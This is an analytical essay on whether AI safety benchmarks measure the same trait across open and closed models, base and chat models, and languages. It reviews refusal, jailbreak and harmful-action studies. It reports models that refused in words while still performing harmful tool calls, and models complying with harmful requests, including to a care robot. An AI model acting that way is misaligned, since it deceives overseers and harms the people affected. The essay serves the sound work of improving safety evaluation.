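Items often clustered by their correct answer. In a task about following directions, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another. An index of this clustering was 0.96 for yes-or-no items and 0.37 for items answered with a letter, where 0 is chance and 1 means that an item's neighbours always share its answer.

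Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, shows how this affects scores. BgGPT, a Bulgarian version of Gemma, got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their overall scores, 49 and 51 per cent, make the two models look about equally able. The simplest explanation is that BgGPT answered "Yes" almost every time and Hebrew-Gemma answered "No" almost every time, but the data record only whether each answer was correct.

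Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each model does on items with a given correct answer. The clustering index for yes-or-no items fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the term could also differ between tasks.

Leaving this term out of the scores changed the ranking considerably. A version of Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761 items, but on 2,158 of those items exactly one of them was right. Without the answer term, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These two were chosen to illustrate the effect, and the median model moved 61 places, or 22 when the term could differ between tasks.

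The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues gave 18 open-weight models items from four benchmarks and scored each model by either the option letter or the full option text it found most likely. With the same prompt, scoring letters produced more clustering by correct answer, so the pattern comes partly from the scoring method. But removing the letter habits statistically did not reproduce the ranking from text scoring. For the 17 models in their main comparison, the adjustment lowered the correlation with that ranking from 0.98 to 0.88.

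Luo and colleagues did not compare families. But if one family's models tend to answer "Yes", a one-trait analysis would find that items whose correct answer is "Yes" favour that family and items whose correct answer is "No" favour the others. This may explain part of what Zheng and Yang found in BBH. Their annotators saw only the text of each question, so they could not have noticed a link with the answer key. The 128 patterns may already account for this tendency, which could be checked directly by testing whether the remaining family effects in BBH correlate with the correct answers.

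Prompt format can have similar effects. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* treats prompt formats as the groups being compared, using five open-weight models and 6,005 formats. Scores depended strongly on the format, and some models were more sensitive to it than others. Giving every family the same format therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the format may suit one family better.

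Answer habits can also distort scores on safety benchmarks that ask for a verdict. A model that calls nearly everything unsafe will do well on the unsafe records in R-Judge and badly on the harmless ones, which may explain why Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.04 on the harmless records. But in HarmBench, a general habit of refusing is much of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, so correcting for it as a bias would remove much of the trait being tested.

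### What changes when a model is closed

Comparing open with closed models raises a problem that comparing open families doesn't, because open and closed models may be different kinds of object. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose complete weights, architecture and code are available, so that anyone can run a fixed version. A closed model takes in text and returns text through a hidden procedure, which may include a system prompt (instructions the provider adds before the user's), filters on the input or output, web search, and more than one language model.

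These additions affect a DIF test in different ways. Suppose an open and a closed model each refuse 60 per cent of the prompts on every topic in a 100-prompt benchmark. The closed model's provider then adds a filter that blocks all 20 prompts about chemical weapons, so the model's score rises from 60 to 68. If every closed model has such a filter, a DIF test that matches models on the other 80 prompts will flag the 20 chemical-weapons prompts.

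Whether the 8 extra points are a bias depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing a product wants the filter included, because the filter will also apply to its users. But including it would mislead a researcher who wants to know which developer's training makes models stricter.

A hidden system prompt that tells the model to be cautious is harder to detect. It may raise the chance of refusal by a similar amount on every prompt, which would look like a higher trait level in a DIF test. If a provider updates the model without notice after a researcher runs HarmBench but before they run SORRY-Bench, the change in the model will look like a difference between the benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues cite a prime number recognition test on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's results changed by up to 60 per cent between March and June 2023.

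They conclude that researchers can compare closed models reliably only in principle, because no provider they know of guarantees lasting access to fixed versions or lets users separate the language model from the rest of the system. If versions were fixed, researchers could compare closed models as complete products but could not explain why one does better. It is reasonable to apply the same limit to safety scores. Readers of a leaderboard that mixes open and closed models should know that it compares bare models with products.

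### What studies have found by access type

Most safety studies that separate open from closed models compare only averages. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) measured how often models complied with harmful instructions to a care robot. The median violation rate was 23.7 per cent for 26 proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for 46 open-weight ones. The groups also differ in other ways. The study treats release date and model size as separate influences, and the worst proprietary model, an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3 per cent.

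DIF alone could explain this gap only if the typical instruction were more than 2 log-odds units harder for open models than for closed models at the same trait level. That difference is larger than the one in the first example, and it would have to apply across the whole benchmark. This seems unlikely, but a DIF test could not rule out a shift shared by every item. It could show whether the gap is spread evenly or comes from particular kinds of instruction.

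Stewart and colleagues also tested whether individual prompts behave differently for open and closed models, using the same HarmBench data and methods as in their comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The closed models passed about 78 per cent of the prompts on average and the open models about 51 per cent, but no prompt appears to have crossed the cut-off for DIF. This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that a few unusual prompts don't explain the gap.

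This is weak evidence of invariance, though. With only 81 models and a correction for 398 tests, the analysis had little power to detect anything but very large effects. The groups' averages are also so far apart that few open models can be matched with the strictest closed ones. Because the test matches models on HarmBench itself, it can't detect a shift that all of HarmBench's prompts share.

No safety study up to late 2026 appears to have compared the correlations between benchmarks in open and closed models, which is necessary for testing configural or metric invariance. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, allows a similar comparison because it tests reasoning about cells with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The two scores correlated at 0.955 among seven open-weight models but only 0.208 among four proprietary ones. With only four models, the 95 per cent interval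 around 0.208 runs from about −0.94 to 0.97, so the underlying correlations could well be the same.

### How the 192-model data could be used

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released data that would allow a better test, because they cover more models, all tested with the same settings. The data include the models' responses as well as the scores.

Having several benchmarks of refusal solves one of the problems with the HarmBench comparison. To test HarmBench, the analyst can estimate each model's strictness from SORRY-Bench, AHB and OR-Bench-Hard, and leave HarmBench out of the matching. If HarmBench as a whole is easier for closed models, nearly all its prompts will then show DIF in the same direction. Each of the other refusal benchmarks can be tested in turn in the same way. The model for each prompt would be

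log-odds of passing = item easiness + a × strictness + b × truthfulness + c × contextual harm + closed-model effect

The analyst estimates the weights a, b and c for each prompt. Including all three factors reduces the risk of mistaking a second trait for DIF, but they don't cover the differences between HarmBench's standard and contextual requests.

Zheng and Yang's approach would guard against choosing anchors that suit one developer. The analyst could put OpenAI and xAI (18 closed models) in one half and Google and Anthropic (15) in the other, divide the developers of open models between the halves, and use the prompts with low DIF in one half to score the models in the other. With so few developers, the two halves could easily disagree, which would be informative because a prompt that favours OpenAI's and xAI's closed models but not Google's and Anthropic's doesn't show an effect of being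 closed.

This sample is too small to test prompts one at a time. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB have 1,410 prompts in total. With 33 closed and about 130 open models, a Bonferroni-corrected test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting DIF only if it reached about 1.9 in log-odds, a sevenfold difference in the odds of passing. The test would usually miss the item in the first example, which has DIF of 1.5, and the dependence between models from the same developer makes DIF even harder to detect.

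Groups of prompts are more promising than single prompts. The analyst could average the closed-model effect over all the prompts about weapons, for instance, or over all those with the same style of disguise. Zheng and Yang found much more consistent effects for whole subjects than for single items. When they picked the subjects that most favoured or disfavoured each family in one half of their data, the effect had the same direction in the other half in 58 of 60 checks. The analyst should report the average effect in percentage points of the benchmark score, with an interval, so that readers can compare it with the published gap between open and closed models.

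A closed model's replies can help to identify filters. If the model answers many prompts on one topic with the same short sentence or an empty reply, while its other refusals vary in wording, a filter is a likely cause. The analyst can then repeat the test without those replies to see how much of the DIF remains.

To interpret the result more confidently, researchers could run a few dozen open models twice, once alone and once behind a cautious system prompt and a classifier such as Llama Guard. Since the weights are the same both times, any DIF between the two runs must come from the additions. If the closed models in the 192-model data show DIF on the same groups of prompts, filters and system prompts are a plausible explanation. If they show DIF on other prompts, the difference more likely comes from how their developers trained them.

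## Comparing base models with chat models

The open and closed models compared so far are all chat models. A base model, which only continues text, may follow a harmful request with an answer, a refusal, a list of similar questions or the rest of an imaginary web page. Refusal benchmarks may therefore not measure strictness among base models at all, in which case a comparison of the two types would fail at the configural step. No study up to late 2026 appears to have fitted a factor model of safety benchmarks to both base and chat models.

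### Whether base models refuse

If no base model refuses, strictness doesn't vary among them, so the factor doesn't exist in that group. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models do not refuse harmful requests by default. It also reports that, in four pairs of base and chat models, the internal activity linked to refusal in the chat model also appears in the base model when the prompt is harmful. A base model may therefore process harmful and harmless requests differently without the difference showing in its replies, which are all that benchmarks score.

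Some recent base models refuse harmful requests. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), three of them declined between 29.5 and 97.5 per cent of direct harmful requests. One possible reason is the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web text into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time against an ordinary base model, compared with 2.9 and 1.0 per cent against two base models whose pretraining included reflections on safety.

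Base models can differ in refusal, but for different reasons than chat models do. If some developers include refusals in their pretraining data and others don't, base models will form two clusters, and pooling them could produce a refusal factor that exists in neither cluster.

### How scoring creates floors

Suppose a base model continues a request for weapon-making instructions with three more questions of the same kind. It has neither refused nor helped, and its score depends on the method:

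| Reply | Program looking for refusal phrases | Judge looking for harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Pass | Pass |
| Harmful instructions | Fail | Fail |
| More questions | Fail | Pass |

If most base models reply with more questions, their scores will cluster near zero under the first method and near 100 under the second. In the suite that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, this would mainly affect AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks scored by string matching. The contextual harm factor could therefore disappear among base models because of the scoring alone.

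A loading can't be estimated from scores that don't vary:

loading = covariance of score and trait / variance of trait

When every model scores zero, the covariance is zero no matter how much the models differ in the trait. Scores near the floor are also misleading, though less obviously, because the IRT curve flattens there as it does near the ceiling. At pass rates of 2 to 5 per cent, the loading in a linear factor model would be about an eighth of its value in the middle of the scale, even for prompts that work identically in both groups.

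Individual prompts have the same problem, because the estimated difficulty of a prompt that every model fails tends to infinity. A prompt that all base models fail may still distinguish between chat models. Removing it from the base group alone would give the two groups different tests, so the analyst has to remove it from both or fix its difficulty in advance.

Chat models can have the opposite problem. Stewart and colleagues point out that a benchmark that almost every model in their pool passes may still measure refusal well among weaker models. A suite could therefore contain some prompts that distinguish only between base models, others that distinguish only between chat models, and few that do both.

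Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the difficulty. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary tasks and then tested their safety. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. The version that did best on the science questions had 48.7 per cent of its replies marked harmful, up from 27.0 per cent before the training. The researchers attribute such results to a loss of capability being scored as a loss of safety. Base models can also produce irrelevant or broken replies, so a judge should label each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer or neither.

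### Choosing the prompt

Evaluators can give base and chat models the same prompt, or give each type a prompt that suits it. For a base model, that usually means including worked examples for it to imitate. The choice of prompt can reverse a comparison, as *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) shows for Llama 2 13B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers had instruction-tuned the model themselves (trained it to follow instructions).

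| Prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Tuned model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples for either | 0.7% | 51.0% | 50.3 points |
| Examples for the base model only | 58.2% | 51.0% | −7.2 points |

If a base model and a chat model are given the same prompt, the gap between their scores comes from the chat model's extra training, including what it learned about the kind of reply a question calls for. Giving each model a prompt that suits it is meant to help both understand the task equally well. However, the gap then combines the effect of the training with the effect of the prompts.

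In a safety test, the examples can also change the behaviour being measured. A base model is likely to refuse more if the examples contain refusals and comply more if they contain only helpful answers. Even small changes to the start of the reply can matter. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter base model, Olmo 3, on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The model gave harmful replies to 42.4 per cent of the unsafe prompts with one opening and 0.2 per cent with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. An apologetic opening led it to refuse safe requests as well.

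A base model's refusal rate on one prompt is weak evidence of how strict the model is in general. Analysts can separate the effects of training and the prompt by testing chat models twice, once in their normal chat format and once with the examples given to the base models. The difference between base and chat models given the same examples reflects training, and the difference between a chat model's two results reflects the prompt.

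### What the 2024 comparison found

The most detailed comparison of safety benchmarks across base and chat models appears to be an older paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether safety scores mainly reflect general capability. The researchers tested 27 base models and 26 chat models, all from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, on 12 capability benchmarks. In each group, they used the first principal component of the results as a capability score. It explained 78.3 per cent of the variance among base models and 70.8 per cent among chat models.

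They then correlated each safety benchmark with the capability score, using ranks. For MT-Bench, which rates replies in conversations, the correlation was 0.642 among base models and 0.787 among chat models. Ren and colleagues report mainly the chat results and say that the analysis "does not change markedly" for base models. Their appendix, however, notes visible differences between the two types in how capability tests correlate with one another. It also gives the correlations for safety benchmarks, some of which differ a great deal. In this selection, a higher score always means safer behaviour:

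| Benchmark | Correlation with capability, base | Correlation with capability, chat |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (lack of hazardous knowledge) | −0.91 | −0.89 |
| Sycophancy (not echoing the user's view) | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA, truth of written answers | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −0.79 | −0.31 |
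| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | −0.32 | 0.29 |

WMDP and the sycophancy test relate to capability in nearly the same way in base and chat models, but HarmBench does not. On HarmBench's direct requests, capability accounts for about 43 per cent of the variation in base models' ranks, but only 3 per cent for chat models. The negative correlation with capability was stronger among base models for all 24 combinations of attack method and type of harm. A likely reason is that weak base models produce useless replies, which count as failed attacks. HarmBench would then partly measure base models' inability to help, and a factor model would need a capability factor for base models that it would hardly need for chat models.

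On BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, the correlation between capability and score has opposite signs for base and chat models. More capable base models did better on BBQ's ambiguous questions, while more capable chat models did worse. Because BBQ provides answer options, an inability to follow instructions is a less obvious explanation for this difference.

These differences are only suggestive. If the models were independent, the gaps for HarmBench, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs would be about 2 to 2.5 times their standard errors. But the appendix has enough data for more than 90 such comparisons, so chance alone would probably produce several gaps this large. The models also aren't fully independent, because each group contains eight from the Qwen1.5 family. The 24 HarmBench results come from the same models, so they don't separately confirm the difference.

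The capability scores also can't show whether base or chat models are more capable on average, because Ren and colleagues standardised the results within each group, which sets both averages to zero. Qwen1.5 110B scores 4.28 among base models and its chat version scores 2.46 among chat models, but this doesn't mean that chat training made it less capable.

### Why correlated scores are not enough

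Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that how well base models perform when given examples correlates significantly with how well instruction-tuned models perform without them. The base models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Their published averages for Llama 2 13B imply a rank correlation of about 0.68 across 21 tasks. They concluded that instruction tuning extends what a base model can do without creating fundamentally new abilities.

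This correlation shows that tasks that are hard for one base model tend to be hard for its tuned version. It differs from the correlations in a factor model, where loadings describe how scores change from one model to another, so estimating them requires many models. The tasks also tested capability, not safety.

Even a perfect correlation across many models wouldn't establish invariance. Suppose three base models score 20, 40 and 60 on a benchmark and their chat versions score 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is 1, although the chat scores follow the rule

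chat score = 40 + 0.5 × base score

If each chat model had the same trait level as its base model, the loading would have halved and the intercept would have shifted. Unequal intercepts add a constant and unequal loadings multiply by a positive number, and neither change affects a correlation. Ren and colleagues tested calibration by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. They found that chat models had 11.5 per cent more error on average than base models, with no major change in how the error correlated with accuracy.

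The results for Llama 2 13B also show that training can have uneven effects. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the tuned model scored 43.7 points higher than the base model with examples. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, it scored 0.6 points lower. The tuning tasks included SNLI but not StoryCloze. This pattern looks more like the effect of training on one benchmark's material than a rise in a single trait.

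Unequal correlations, for their part, don't prove unequal loadings:

correlation = loading × standard deviation of trait / standard deviation of score

The two MT-Bench correlations could arise with identical loadings and errors if capability varied about one and a half times as much among chat models as among base models. A difference in spread can't reverse a correlation's sign, though, so the results for BBQ and CrowS-Pairs would be stronger evidence against invariance if replicated. Ren and colleagues also report slopes for TruthfulQA, which are closer to loadings. The slope is 30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models, but these aren't directly comparable either, because the researchers defined the unit of capability separately in each group.

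### When the benchmark decides the verdict

The fine-tuning study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues comes closer to testing safety benchmarks before and after training, although it started from a chat model. They combined 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources and used Llama Guard to judge the replies. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it gave a much smaller share of harmful replies than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but a larger share on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests.

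If one trait determined both results and the benchmarks worked the same way before and after training, the two scores should have moved in the same direction. The judge was the same, so a change of judge can't explain the disagreement. The benchmarks may measure different traits, or training may have changed how at least one of them works, as Sühr and colleagues' argument about fine-tuning would predict. The disagreement could also be due to chance, since the researchers chose this as the clearest case from several models and training sets.

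Results can also depend on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same replies with SORRY-Bench's own judge, which checks whether the model complied. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful replies became less common during training, while compliance rose overall. A reply can partly comply without being harmful, so the same training may affect a refusal factor and a harmfulness factor differently.

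### A matched-pair test

A study that pairs each base model with its chat version could settle much of this. Ren and colleagues list a close chat counterpart for every base model except Yi 9B, but they analysed the two groups separately. Their 26 pairs would also be too few. A paired statistical model of refusal strictness alone, with four benchmarks for each type, has 29 parameters: eight loadings, eight intercepts, eight error variances, four correlated errors and the correlation between the two traits. About 60 pairs would give two pairs per parameter. The sample would be open-weight models, because developers of closed models rarely offer the base versions.

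Comparing base models with their official chat versions can't show which part of the training caused a difference. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) notes that developers don't disclose how they trained these versions, and that the results vary widely. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, for example, complied with about 70 per cent of clearly harmful requests. Researchers should therefore add a second set of pairs by training the same base models with one published recipe. This takes little compute for small models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues needed about eight hours on one graphics processor to tune a model on 20,000 examples, so 60 models of similar size would take about 480 processor-hours.

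Knowing the training recipe also helps researchers choose anchors, because they can check that the training data contain nothing resembling the anchor benchmarks. They can also train another copy of each model with HarmBench-style prompts added to the data. The test should then detect a higher HarmBench intercept in those copies. If it doesn't, a finding of invariance elsewhere would be weak evidence.

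Researchers should give base models and chat models the same examples, and also test the chat models in their normal format. They should repeat the test with examples that contain no refusals. One judge should sort all replies into refusals, harmful answers and neither, and people should check a sample from each type of model.

Before fitting any factor model, the researchers need to check for floor effects. If base models pass about 5 per cent of HarmBench's 296 prompts, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is no larger, the scores can't be used to tell base models apart. The next check is whether the refusal factor fits the base models alone, with each loading having the same sign as it does among chat models.

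If either check fails, researchers can report how often each model type refuses, but they can't describe the difference as a gain in strictness. If both pass, they can move to the metric and scalar steps. Unequal loadings or intercepts in the official pairs alone would point to differences between developers' training methods. If they also appeared in the pairs trained with the published recipe, chat training itself would be the more likely cause.

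## Comparing the same models across languages

A base model and its chat version are two different models, but a comparison of languages can use the same model throughout. If a model scores lower in Swahili than in English, a difference between developers or model sizes can't be the reason. Four other explanations remain:

- The model behaves differently. If its developer did most of the safety training in English, it may refuse less readily in Swahili.
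- The translated prompt asks for something else. A translator may soften a threat or lose a double meaning.
- The model doesn't understand the prompt and gives a useless reply.
- The judge makes more mistakes in one language than in the other.

The first is a change in the trait, but the other three change how the trait turns into a score, so they are failures of invariance.

### How missed prompts can look like strictness

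Suppose a model gives a safe reply to 70 per cent of the harmful prompts it understands and answers 90 per cent of the benign prompts it understands. When it misses a prompt, its reply is useless, and the judge counts a useless reply to a harmful prompt as safe. Then

safe replies = share understood × 70% + share missed

benign prompts answered = share understood × 90%

| Prompts understood | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Benign prompts answered |
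|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 90% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| 70% | 79% | 63% |
| 50% | 85% | 45% |

If each row is a different model, all four are equally strict with the prompts they understand, but models that understand less appear safer and less helpful. Differences in refusal strictness produce the same pattern in the eight-benchmark suite, where HarmBench loads positively and OR-Bench-Hard loads negatively. A configural test could therefore pass even if the factor reflects strictness in English and comprehension in Swahili.

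The metric step is more likely to detect the problem. In the table, losing 10 points of comprehension raises the safety score by 3 points and lowers the benign score by 9. Strictness would probably affect the two scores in a different ratio, and if so, the loadings would differ between the languages.

The result also depends on how the judge scores useless replies. If it counted them as unsafe, the model that understands 70 per cent of prompts would score 49 per cent for safety instead of 79. Both scores would then fall as comprehension fell, and the factor would look like general ability.

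### Measuring missed prompts in African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and seven African languages. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as refused, harmful or deflected. A deflected reply neither refuses nor gives the harmful help, usually because it is off topic, so this third label shows when a model has missed the prompt. The averages below cover 16 models and six of the African languages, leaving out isiXhosa because some of its results are missing.

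| Reply to a harmful prompt | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Harmful | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

The size of the language gap depends on how an evaluator treats deflections. If they count as safe, unsafe replies were 1.4 points more common in the African languages than in English. If only refusals count as safe, the gap grows to 15.4 points. If the evaluator leaves deflections out, models refused 83 per cent of the remaining prompts in English and 78 per cent in the African languages.

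The choice matters even more for individual models. With deflections included, GPT-3.5 looks slightly safer in the African languages, where it gave harmful replies to 38.1 per cent of prompts, compared with 39.9 per cent in English. With deflections excluded, the figures are 68 per cent in the African languages and 41 per cent in English, because GPT-3.5 deflected 44.1 per cent of the African-language prompts and only 3.8 per cent of the English ones. Grok 4.3's deflections rose only from 3.4 per cent in English to 10.3 per cent in the African languages. The loss of comprehension therefore seems to vary between models, which creates the false trade-off in the example.

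For the eight models with published results, the average share of benign prompts answered fell from 40 per cent in English to 33 per cent in the African languages. Excluding deflections, it was 45 per cent in both, so deflections account for the whole drop in helpfulness. The same models' refusals of harmful prompts fell from 83 to 77 per cent even when deflections were excluded, so deflections can't explain that drop.

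Some deflections are probably careful partial answers rather than failures to understand the prompt, since Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9 per cent of harmful prompts in English, which it presumably understands. Leaving deflections out also assumes that a model would have treated the prompts it did not understand like the ones it did.

Akinode and colleagues also asked native speakers to label replies from five models to the same 50 harmful prompts in six languages. Three people labelled each reply, and the majority label counted. The last column leaves out deflections.

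| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 53% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 53% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 56% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 45% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 59% |

Judged by harmful replies alone, models look safest in Amharic. Once deflections are left out, Amharic has the worst result and Swahili the best.

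Mixing English into the prompts, as many bilingual speakers do, reduced deflections without consistently increasing harmful replies. Models therefore seem to have refused many of the prompts they could now understand.

### When the content changes with the language

Native speakers corrected the machine-translated African-language prompts, which should have removed the worst translation errors. The researchers also deliberately changed some of the content. One set of 100 prompts is a faithful translation of JailbreakBench, an English benchmark. A second set adapts the same 100 prompts to African settings, for example by naming local school exams. A third has 343 new prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English and translators adapted to each language's setting. All three sets also exist in English.

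Averaging the published results of nine models gives these figures:

| Prompt set | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation | 5.8% | 15.3% | 92.4% | 74.9% |
| Adapted | 17.0% | 20.5% | 76.0% | 59.9% |
| Newly written | 22.5% | 20.0% | 69.8% | 57.0% |

Adapting the prompts nearly tripled harmful replies even when they stayed in English. A study comparing the original English prompts with the adapted African-language ones would find a gap of 14.7 points, mostly from the new content.

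The table also roughly indicates whether intercepts are equal. Under scalar invariance, all three language gaps would come from the same change in the trait, so they should have the same sign. But for harmful replies, the African languages are 9.5 points worse on the faithful translations, 3.5 points worse on the adapted prompts and 2.5 points better on the new ones. The gap is larger on the faithful translations than on the new prompts for eight of the nine models, so the difference doesn't come from one unusual model.

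How the researchers selected the new prompts probably explains part of this. They kept only prompts that GPT-5.2 did not easily refuse, which favoured English wording that gets past a model's safeguards. Translation may have removed some of that effect. More deflections would also have reduced the number of harmful replies. When the score is the refusal rate instead, the three gaps are much closer together, at 17.5, 16.1 and 12.8 points. Whether these prompt sets look comparable across languages therefore depends partly on which label is used as the score.

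Nine models are far too few to estimate loadings, so this is not a formal test. But it is more informative about intercepts than a study with one score per language, because those scores could differ for any of the four reasons.

### Judges that err more in one language

As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers' majority label on 80 per cent of Swahili replies but only 57 per cent of Amharic ones, and it averaged 65 per cent over the six languages. Two other judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged only 70 and 68 per cent, and both also did worse in Amharic than in Swahili. The published check has no English replies, so it doesn't show how much worse the judges are in these languages than in English.

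The sample suggests which direction the errors run. According to the native speakers, the five models refused 35 per cent of the prompts in the sample, while according to GPT-4.1 they refused 66 per cent of the full set in the same languages. The sample may contain prompts that the models were unusually unlikely to refuse, but GPT-4.1 may also be counting many other replies as refusals. If so, the true drop in refusals between English and the African languages could be larger than the published one.

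Judge errors can affect both intercepts and loadings. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5 per cent of harmless replies as harmful in both languages, but it detects 95 per cent of harmful replies in English and only 75 per cent in Yoruba. Then

measured harmful rate in English = 5% + 0.90 × true rate

measured harmful rate in Yoruba = 5% + 0.70 × true rate

If the true rate is 40 per cent in both languages, the judge reports 41 per cent in English and 33 per cent in Yoruba. A true difference of 10 points between models also shrinks to 9 points in English and 7 in Yoruba.

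If every benchmark in the suite used this judge, all the Yoruba loadings would shrink by the same proportion. This would appear in a factor model as a smaller spread of strictness in Yoruba, so the metric step would pass. The scalar step might still fail, because the error in a benchmark's average grows with the true rate, from 2 points when the true rate is 10 per cent to 8 points when it is 40 per cent.

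### Harmful actions in five languages

Language gaps also appear when models act through software tools. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests, such as one to hide female job applicants from a recruiter. They wrote the requests in Portuguese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Each request had six versions, five of which added social pressure such as a deadline or an order from a superior. The researchers ran every version with a neutral system prompt and with an "ethical" one that told the models to refuse harmful requests.

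The researchers compared each model's rate of harmful actions in other languages with its rate in English. The table shows how many of the 30 models did worse or better than in English; the rest had equal rates, mostly zero. The p-values account for the four comparisons under each system prompt.

| Language | Ethical prompt: worse / better | p | Neutral prompt: worse / better | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
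| Hindi | 14 / 4 | 0.006 | 18 / 8 | 0.035 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 | 0.007 | 13 / 11 | 0.18 |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 | 0.37 | 22 / 4 | 0.003 |
| Mandarin | 7 / 9 | 0.46 | 19 / 7 | 0.16 |

Only Hindi differs from English under both system prompts, and its result under the neutral prompt is fragile. When Bonás and colleagues used only the 102 scenarios with complete data, the p-value rose to 0.081.

Translation errors could have contributed to these gaps because nobody systematically checked the translations. Portuguese is the original language, so a bad translation into Portuguese can't explain its higher rate under the ethical prompt. But the English version is a translation, and if Claude made the English requests sound more obviously wrong than the originals, English would look safer in all four comparisons.

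The judge, o4-mini, is a less likely explanation. One author labelled 83 Portuguese replies and agreed with the judge on 89 per cent of them, but the researchers did not repeat this check in the other languages. They also ran the tests on a count that needs no judge, the number of tool calls other than database look-ups, and found the same four significant differences. This count includes defensive actions, such as reporting a request to the compliance department, so it doesn't measure only harm.

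Some models refused in words while carrying out the request. The judge put substantive tool calls in this category at rates from 3 per cent in Spanish to 16 per cent in Mandarin. An evaluator who read only the text would therefore miss more harmful actions in Mandarin than in Spanish. These percentages are uncertain, because the human labeller confirmed only two thirds of the judge's Portuguese cases.

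A model may also avoid harm because it can't use the tools. To check this, the researchers paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate tasks that need the same tools, and models completed 83 per cent of these tasks. The harmful-action rate was 9.5 per cent across all pairs and 9.9 per cent across pairs where the model completed the legitimate task, so inability to use the tools evidently has little effect on the overall rate. But these figures combine all five languages, so they don't show how much this inability contributes to the gaps between languages.

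The effect of language varied widely between models. Under the ethical prompt, Llama 3.1 8B took a harmful action in 1.2 per cent of English cases and 40.2 per cent of Hindi ones, while 12 of the 30 models had the same rate in both languages. If the Hindi wording had made every request equally harder to recognise as harmful, it should have affected more of the models. But the variation doesn't show that the test works differently in Hindi, because Llama may be much less strict in that language.

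### Opposite gaps in Norwegian and English

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, found that one model family scored as safer in English and another in Norwegian. An auditor model plays a user for several turns, and a judge then rates the conversation. The ratings are converted to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. They tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 and three of Gemma 3 on four sets of Norwegian scenarios and three sets of English ones, and ran each combination ten times.

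The Norwegian sets cover healthcare, language, public services and safety, while the English sets cover health, safety and following a system prompt, and neither group is a translation of the other. The last column below uses only health and safety, which occur in both languages.

| Model | English minus Norwegian, all sets | Health and safety only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +45 | +37.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +37 | +25.5 |
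| Qwen3.5 27B | +24 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +21 | +4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −10 | −10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −14 | −14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −22 | −24.5 |

Restricting the topics removes much of Qwen's English advantage, especially for the two largest models. Those two models score almost the same on health in both languages, so most of their overall gap comes from the other sets. The reversal remains, but scenarios can differ in difficulty even on the same topic.

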